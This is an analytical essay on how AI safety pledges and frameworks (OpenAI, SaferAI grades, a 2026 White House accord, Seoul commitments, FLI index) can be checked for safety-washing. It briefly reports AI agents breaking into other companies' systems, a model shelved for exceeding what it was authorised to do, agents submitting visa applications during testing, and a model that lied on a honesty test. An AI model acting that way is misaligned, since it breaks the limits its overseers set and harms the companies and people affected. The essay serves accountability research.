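The hypothetical pledge "We may pause development if the risks become unacceptable" names an actor but commits it to nothing, because "may" only permits a pause that the company was already free to make. Defining "unacceptable" would hardly help. A much better pledge would be "We will not release a model that passes this test until an outside laboratory has published a report confirming that our safeguards work." Readers would still want to know who runs the test and whether the company could withdraw the pledge shortly before the launch.

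### OpenAI's framework, clause by clause

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) ask similar questions about OpenAI's frontier safety framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They examine the second version, which OpenAI published in April 2025 to replace a "Beta" version from December 2023. Their method comes from affordance theory, which began in psychology and deals with what an object lets people do or pushes them to do. In the theory's terms, a car "requests" that the driver wear a seat belt if it chimes until the belt is on, and "demands" it if the car won't start otherwise.

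They sorted the framework's clauses into these classes:

- a demand, which the person has no way round;
- a request, which the person can decline;
- encouragement or discouragement, which makes an action more or less likely;
- permission, where the framework merely allows an action;
- a refusal, which rules the action out.

The class depends on the person as well as the clause, since someone can only use a power that they know about, are able to use and have the standing to use. Coggins and colleagues considered three actors. "OpenAI Leadership" means the chief executive or whomever he designates. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders who recommend safeguards, and the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of directors. Some of the classifications are:

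| What the framework provides | Actor | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership appoints the advisory group and is responsible for its resources | Chief executive | Request |
| Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations | Chief executive | Allow |
| The group cannot "filibuster" a decision by leadership | Advisory group | Refuse |
| The group should keep its recommendations targeted and "non-disruptive" where it can | Advisory group | Request |
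| The board may reverse a decision | Board committee | Request |

They found no demands. They classed only one clause as a refusal, the one that stops the safety advisers from blocking the chief executive.

One paper compared OpenAI's framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from published work into 24 categories. The framework calls for regular tests of whether a model could help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or speed up AI development. Those tests cover parts of three categories. For nuclear and radiological weapons, and for AI that escapes human control, the framework calls only for research. In most of the 24 categories, including discrimination and misinformation, OpenAI can choose whether to test.

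This finding reflects the framework's scope more than its strength. OpenAI wrote it for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unequal treatment of job applicants falls below that threshold. OpenAI also describes the framework as one part of a larger "safety stack", and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for problems including bias, factual errors and deception.

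Their claim that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm is also doubtful. Their evidence is that OpenAI deleted the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in how it carried out the policy. Every threshold policy has a range below the threshold where no special measures apply, and removing the labels for that range doesn't encourage release. "Allows" would have been a fairer classification. One could still reasonably object that the threshold is too high, but that is a disagreement about how much risk to accept.

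The finding about the chief executive is much better supported. He picks the advisers, decides their resources, and can reject their recommendations or decide without them. The main check on him is the board. Coggins and colleagues discount it partly on the grounds that Sam Altman co-leads the board's safety committee. That was true when OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, but he left it that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The board's power to reverse a release is therefore real and held by people other than the chief executive, though nothing obliges them to use it.

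OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system. Coggins and colleagues treat this as a sign of a race to the bottom and give the conditions only in an endnote. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had made an announcement, but OpenAI alone decides whether the other conditions are met.

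Coggins and colleagues complain that safety policies claim more than they commit anyone to do, which is equivalent to accusing OpenAI of "safety-washing", though they don't use the term. Part of their argument is that OpenAI's framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". Many contracts are also PDF files, but they bind people because courts will enforce them. Courts may now enforce safety frameworks too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though they add that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

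### SaferAI's scores

Almost every voluntary policy can be overridden by someone, so testing for that doesn't help a reader tell a careful company from a careless one. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, designed their assessment for comparison. They graded the frameworks that twelve developers published after the 2024 Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria. For each criterion, they recorded a score, a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can dispute each of the 780 judgments separately.

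The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An ideal framework would begin with the greatest risk the developer is willing to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. The developer would then choose one measurement of danger and one of protection, and link them. For instance, if beginners using the model can complete a given share of the steps towards making a pathogen, then its safeguards must stop hired attackers a given share of the time. If the developer can't achieve that protection, it pauses. A commitment in this form specifies both what the developer must do and when it must do it.

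No framework came near the ideal. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best practice they found at any developer on each criterion would score 54%, which they call the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
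| Treating risks, by safeguards and other measures | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is the most useful number in the study because readers can use it to test the usual excuse that nobody knows how to do better yet. The excuse is weak for governance, since developers have between them already written down most of what SaferAI wants. It is stronger for risk analysis, where the industry's best practices together score only 39% and some of the necessary science may not exist.

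Most of the twelve developers scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed in advance, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many of their thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable definition. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do. They used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development, often without making clear who has the final say.

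Independent checks were rare too. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive in charge of managing risk, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Some developers had weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks. They didn't record what they changed and why, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat from the original pledge.

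The percentages should be read with caution. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, is also the lead author of the template behind the criteria, so SaferAI was measuring companies against its own idea of good practice. Stelling and colleagues concede that the scoring involves judgment, that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They graded documents, so a company could raise its score by revising the text without changing its practices.

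A low score doesn't prove safety-washing, because a developer that promises little and advertises little hasn't misled anyone. A company is safety-washing when its framework is vague but it tells the public that the framework keeps dangerous models off the market.

The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% was for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026, so anyone citing a score should first check which version of the policy it applies to.

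### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign.

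The accord is 308 words long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of them. It describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways;
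- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The accord touches on catastrophic risk by mentioning biosecurity and chemical threats, though the signers did not specify how much harm they had in mind. The hacking clause was topical because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

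| Question | Answer in the accord |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The six signers. It calls "every company" responsible for safe development, but the others have promised nothing |
| How strong is the verb? | "Implement", "empower", "designate"; the signers "are committed to doing this" |
| What triggers action? | Any "issues" that someone identifies; no capability level, test result or date |
| Who decides? | The company's own team and board committee |
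| Who checks? | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated qualifications |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing |
| Who can change it? | No rule; the signers meet to set standards, and laws may follow |

The pledge's wording is stronger than much of the coverage suggested. Hindustan Times reported what companies are "expected" to do, and The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* described what they "should" do. But near the end of the pledge, the signers declare that their companies are committed to these controls whether or not anyone requires them. The promise makes clear who is committed, although it sets no deadline.

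The weakest words in the accord are "as intended", which appear four times. Companies undertake to check that their technology and controls operate as intended, but each company decides what is intended. If a developer deliberately sells a model with few safeguards, and the model helps a customer with something dangerous, it has operated as intended. An auditor could truthfully report that every control was running as designed even if the design was poor. Nothing in the accord would make a company delay a release because a model had become too dangerous. OpenAI's framework has loopholes, but it at least includes the possibility of such a delay.

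Much therefore depends on the auditors. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the signers did not agree on a testing method or a common auditor appointed by the government. *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece by Desai (2026), describes the problem as a "giant loophole" in its headline and includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" in its summary. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she knows the field and would profit from stricter rules about who may work in it.

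The auditors' findings go to the board, and the accord has no provision for publishing them. Yet IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signers as saying that the four steps "will give each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology. An auditor's report may well raise or lower the board's confidence, but customers and the public would still have to take the company's word. If any sentence in the accord is safety-washing, the claim about public confidence is the best candidate.

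Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it has no court to interpret it and no procedure for amending it. According to The National Law Review, it creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. Trump also spoke, accurately, of companies "self-policing". Someone who heard only the comparison with a constitution could come away badly misinformed about the accord, whose text shows that the signers regard legislation as a matter for later.

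#### The case for it

Supporters can point to several possible benefits of a voluntary accord. The National Law Review describes as significant the endorsement by some of the largest technology companies of a principle familiar from banking, that management should not be the only judge of its own controls. It adds that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in what the laboratories build. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

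The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This may matter more than any of the four layers, because a company that adopts a costly precaution alone gives its rivals an advantage, and a shared standard removes that worry. But competitors who agree to hold back a product can face accusations of collusion under antitrust law. The pledge has no legal force, so it can't exempt them from a statute, though the president's signature might reassure their lawyers. Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission enforces antitrust law, has also accused these companies of using safety as a "moat".

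The signers also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Because of the word "may", this statement commits them to nothing, but it could still embarrass a company that later told Congress that outside audits were unworkable.

#### The case against it

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) presents the accord as a step backwards. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release. By September, amid growing calls for regulation, he was endorsing checks that companies arrange themselves. The accord neither cancels nor mentions the government's own testing.

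AI Central objected that the signers already had the controls they were promising. SaferAI's results suggest this can't be true of all of them, at least on paper. SaferAI graded twelve developers, including all six signers, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, so at least one signer had no provision for it in its framework. The accord commits that company to something new, but it may only describe what others were already doing, as critics also said of the commitments that AI companies gave the Biden White House in 2023.

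### From September to December 2026

The government followed up first. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to recommend how the federal government should oversee AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. After its first meeting, Clayton said the task force had set out "a protocol and path" for ensuring that companies implement the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The task force also asked the president's science advisers to study the risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

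Clayton's language soon became firmer than the accord's. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the task force is considering a duty to report such incidents. One of his examples was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during testing. The reporting duty was only under consideration in October, but it would supply some of what the accord lacks, because people outside the company can recognise an incident that triggers it.

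Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports criticism of the task force from two Democratic members of Congress. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise, in effect asking whether it was safety-washing. The administration's best answer would be to set deadlines for required actions, and it set some on 3 December.

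That day officials met the signers (with SpaceX in xAI's place), and the White House announced a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) both report its contents:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when they will put the internal controls in place |
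| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing their internal safety controls.

The timetable is real progress on one of the accord's defects. In September nobody could have said when a company had broken its pledge. From January, people can check whether each signer has hired an auditor, if it announces the hiring. But the timetable comes from a White House statement, so a critic who wants to hold a particular company to it should look for that company's own version of the promise.

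The companies are to hire auditors by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, and they have set no date for the auditing standards. An auditor who starts work on 1 January may have little to audit against except what the client says it intended. The wording is softest for the board meeting, which the White House says each company "will aim to" hold by 31 January, so a company that tries but misses the date will not have broken its promise.

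## Checking safety promises against conduct

The accord signers' deadline for hiring an auditor is easier to check than most safety promises. Most promises have no deadline, and many combine several commitments in one sentence, so a company can keep some and neglect the rest. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warns that vague frameworks make it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. A checker therefore has to work out what a company promised before looking at what it did.

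### From a promise to a list of items

1. Find the wording that was in force on the day of the disputed act, and note its date.
2. Split it into separate undertakings. "We will have outside experts test every major model and publish the results" contains at least two, since a company can commission the tests and keep the results to itself.
3. Decide which products each undertaking covers and when it falls due.
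4. Before looking for evidence, write down what would show that the company kept the undertaking and what would show that it didn't.
5. Ask the company, and record its answer.
6. Enter each item as kept, broken, not yet due, or without public evidence.

Gallagher describes an unusually precise promise by xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such policies. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding models do. The wording of xAI's framework should settle the dispute. Unless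 it included an exception for coding models, the promise counts as broken.

A company's silence about whether it kept a safety promise is a breach only if it promised to publish something. A company that promised to guard its models against theft did not promise to describe the guards, and it may have good reasons to keep them secret. In such cases, silence is weak evidence that the promise was broken, though the evidence is stronger if competitors have described the same precautions without coming to harm.

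### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the original, and wrote criteria for every item. For example, a company got the point for empowering its trust and safety team only if it named the team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 76%, and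 the whole group settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. The White House had not said how much testing is enough or what "protecting children" requires.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple worst with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-made audio and images | 92% |
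| Public reports on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Testing by people who try to make the model misbehave | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two different average scores for protecting weights because they score Palantir at zero in their text and at 100% in their table. The commitment with the lowest average score is the same whichever figure is used for Palantir.

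The high score for watermarks is inflated because half of the sixteen companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The companies that did make them still averaged 84%. The only items that all sixteen satisfied were joining a forum on safety and reporting what their models can do, which is hard to distinguish from advertising. Only Google and Inflection got the point for an empowered trust and safety team. Vaintrob had listed well-publicised but powerless safety teams as a form of safety-washing, and the public record couldn't rule this out for the other fourteen companies.

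#### Good at one kind of safety

A company's total score may not show which harms it has worked on. The table below uses Wang and colleagues' scores for the six highest-scoring companies, but the grouping is this reference's own. One group has six items on watermarks, privacy and children. The other has five items relevant to catastrophic risk: testing for every danger the White House listed, sharing non-public information with the government, and three precautions against the theft of model weights.

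| Company | Watermarks, privacy and children (out of 6) | Dangerous capabilities and theft (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 4 |
| Google | 6 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 2 |
| Amazon | 6 | 1 |
| Meta | 6 | 0 |

Google's total of 77% is close to OpenAI's 83%, but their scores differ widely on the items that a reader worried about catastrophe would check first. Google could truthfully advertise its total and still mislead that reader.

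Google may have addressed those dangers despite its low scores. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document, and it would be surprising if Google did nothing to guard its weights. The testing item also gave no credit to a company that missed any area on the White House's list, which ran from biological weapons to bias. Meta received its zero while it was giving away the weights of its main model, so precautions against stealing them would have had little purpose.

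Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. They defend their reliance on public documents partly by arguing that each precaution for protecting model weights had been described by at least one company, so some disclosure must be compatible with security. That is a good argument for publishing more, but it doesn't show that companies broke their commitments by not publishing.

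A point can also overstate what a company did. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal.

The researchers were less lenient with companies that announced their own success. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers gave that point only for information that goes beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but didn't say whether they covered its AI systems. The researchers don't call either claim safety-washing, but both are closer to it than a low score is, because each company told the public it had kept a promise without supplying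 the evidence. Anthropic's practice is better because its web page lists each of its commitments beside the actions it says it took, so critics at least know where to look.

### Who published the framework promised in Seoul?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies committed to publishing a safety framework, so a missing framework counts against them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists the first sixteen signers, and four more joined later. The law firm Freshfields noted at the time that details of the companies' danger thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Some late signers may have had little time, since the UK government added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page as late as 7 February 2025, days before that summit opened.

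METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models and helped to invent these frameworks, keeps a list of them. An early version of the list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is undated, but it includes xAI's February 2025 draft and the "Beta" framework that OpenAI replaced in April, so it must come from the weeks after the deadline. Later counts are in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and, for some of the signers, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

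| Date | Source | Signers with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Between February and April 2025 | METR | 11 of 20 |
| December 2025 | METR | 12 of 20, after Nvidia published one |
| 3 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Five of the seven signers it examined; Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had none |

In its later list, METR names six of the remaining eight as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It lists IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count all eight as having failed to honour the commitment. That seems right even for IBM and Samsung if the promise was a framework for severe risks, though they did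 more than the other six.

Zhang and colleagues quote two promises the signers made besides publishing a document: to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company couldn't keep its risks below them. METR recorded which frameworks contained the main parts of that commitment: thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Twelve of the twenty signers had published a document, but only six had all three parts in writing in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi.

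### Three disputed promises

#### OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. It dissolved the team less than a year later, in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company.

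Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. Leike was describing a celebrated team that lacked the means to do its job, though he did not call this safety-washing. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the episode shows how weak voluntary commitments are, since nobody outside OpenAI could require it to explain itself.

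Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had more to do and said it was committed to doing it. That summer, under questioning from US senators, OpenAI said it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team.

The promise has several parts, and they come out differently:

- **Recipient.** OpenAI has a fair point, because its announcement said that it expected many teams to contribute.
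- **Purpose.** The reply is weaker here. OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and "safety work" could include a filter for rude chatbot answers.
- **Amount.** There is no public evidence, since OpenAI has published neither how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 nor how much it has since spent on the problem.
- **Deadline.** The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that the promise isn't due.

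The deadline is a poor excuse for saying nothing. OpenAI has acquired far more computing power since 2023, so a fifth of what it had then is now a much smaller share of its total. If OpenAI has kept the promise, it could prove it by publishing two numbers.

#### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google promised in the 2023 White House commitments to publish reports on all significant new public releases within their scope, including safety test results. It promised public transparency again in Seoul. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, which describes a model and its tests. Google published a short card about three weeks later and fuller results of tests for dangerous capabilities at the end of April.

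That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. This kind of complaint, about broken promises, is often called safety-washing. Google had told the news site TechCrunch in April that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model was generally available. It replied to the letter that it was honouring the commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

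Google's distinction between experimental and general release isn't persuasive. Paying customers could use the model on the first day and everyone else within days, which is a public release in any ordinary sense. However, neither promise specified how many days Google had to publish. The evidence supports a charge that Google published late, when many people were already using the model, but not the separate and more serious charge that it skipped the tests.

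A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated a mode of Gemini 3 called Deep Think. Google's framework called for new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that the company had run more. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, Google's first answer was misleading, but the inference depends on timing and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

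#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if a model became dangerous and adequate safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version that dropped this commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now undertakes only to consider a pause, under conditions that depend on what its competitors are doing. (METR has since listed a version 3.1.)

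Critics objected at once. METR's policy director, whom Zhang and colleagues quote, worried that giving up clear thresholds could lead to a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises so gradually that nobody reacts. A Future of Life Institute reviewer thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Gallagher adds that Anthropic had already written a separate, thinner framework to comply with California's law, leaving its detailed promises in the document that no court would enforce. These criticisms amount to saying that Anthropic gained a reputation from a promise it gave up when keeping it became difficult, and none of them depends on the term "safety-washing".

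Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also defended the change. He said the old rules had put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a ruinous slowdown. He didn't believe the company had made unreasonable judgments.

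Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, and none of these critics shows that it crossed one of its thresholds without safeguards while the pledge was in force. The right entry is therefore "withdrawn", which should probably be added to the list of four results. A withdrawal is more honest than a secret breach, but people who joined, funded or politically supported Anthropic because of the pledge still lost something, and the company's reasons for withdrawing it were foreseeable. Whether Anthropic misled them depends on how firm it made the pledge sound, given that it could rewrite the policy at any time.

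If, as Karnofsky's defence implies, a strict rule puts pressure on a company to find its own models harmless, outsiders have reason to distrust every such finding, including those made before February 2026. The best remedy would be to have someone outside the company judge the models. Weakening the rule also reduces the pressure, but it removes most of the protection.

Anthropic is still bound by its Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds, and that commitment has no exception for what rivals do. But each company sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic could keep the promise by raising them.

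### Grades from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers much more than promises. Until 3 June, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of them answered. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. On the American scale it used, A is 4, F is 0, and C+ begins at 2.3.

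| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
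| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Every company except xAI and Mistral did better on current harms than on existential safety, and those two failed both. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

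The institute warns that companies assessing risk define dangerous capabilities so narrowly that they invite the charge of "safety-washing", meaning that each presents its product as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. It also says that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

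The institute campaigns on the issue it grades. Besides its 2023 letter on a pause, it organised a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, so a company can lose marks for declining to support the institute's campaign. Another is whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. Two indicators out of 37 can't explain a row of Fs, but the choice of reviewers may matter more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are known for their concern about advanced AI. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether less worried reviewers marked differently.

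Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told Axios that the index penalises developers that do so. It said that customers can build in the safety controls they need and that independent researchers can examine the models. The reply is somewhat persuasive on governance, but it doesn't excuse Mistral for not having published the framework it promised in Seoul.

The institute's factual findings are more useful than its letter grades. Anyone can check whether Mistral has a framework or Meta has changed its pledge, whatever they think of the institute. A D+ for existential safety summarizes expert opinion, and a reader who thinks extinction is very unlikely has little reason to accept it.

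### When safety costs money

Some conduct counts in the companies' favour. In late September 2026 Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A month earlier Anthropic had announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for several weeks.

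A company gives up little by issuing a statement of concern. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in the summer of 2026, provided that leading companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither offered to go first. A company could endorse a pause on those conditions whether or not it wanted one.

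How far a costly act should change anyone's mind depends on how likely an insincere company would have been to do the same:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a sincere company would do it ÷ chance that an insincere one would)

Suppose a critic starts with even odds and thinks a sincere company would shelve such a model 80% of the time. If an insincere one would do so 10% of the time, the odds rise to eight to one. If it would do so 40% of the time, they rise only to two to one. (The percentages are invented to show the arithmetic.)

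The higher figure seems more realistic for GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, so another incident could have brought lawsuits and new laws. OpenAI had also begun selling GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it lost less by waiting. Anthropic's pause was short and partial, and it came after similar break-ins by its own models. These acts are evidence that the companies will accept a loss when a danger is immediate and public, but weaker evidence that a company will do so when only it can see the danger and a rival is about to overtake it.

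Anthropic had made a costlier choice earlier in the year. According to the Future of Life Institute, it lost a Pentagon contract after refusing a demand for unrestricted use of its model, because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. An insincere company would have had less reason to refuse, although refusing may have pleased some employees and customers. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic takes those two limits seriously, but little evidence of whether it would stop training a model it could no longer control.

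Sincerity also doesn't rule out safety-washing. Executives who fear a catastrophe can still overstate how well their safeguards work, perhaps because they have convinced themselves. A company that shelves one model for good reasons may still owe the public an account of the computing power it promised in 2023.

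## Testing safety claims that rest on benchmark scores

Developers often release a model with a system card, a long document that describes the tests they ran and gives the scores. Many of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which let people compare models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that the major laboratories often present these scores as signs of progress on safety. But a model can do better on a test with "safety" in its title simply because it has become better at answering questions. The developer can then present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, as Scholl suspected Adept of doing, and the score looks like harder evidence than a pledge.

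*Safetywashing*, the 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, offers a way to check. If more capable models nearly always get higher marks on a safety benchmark, a high mark mostly shows that a model is capable. Ren and colleagues call the strength of this link the capabilities correlation, and they measure it as follows:

1. Put the scores of many models on ordinary capability tests into a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They used 26 chat models and twelve tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
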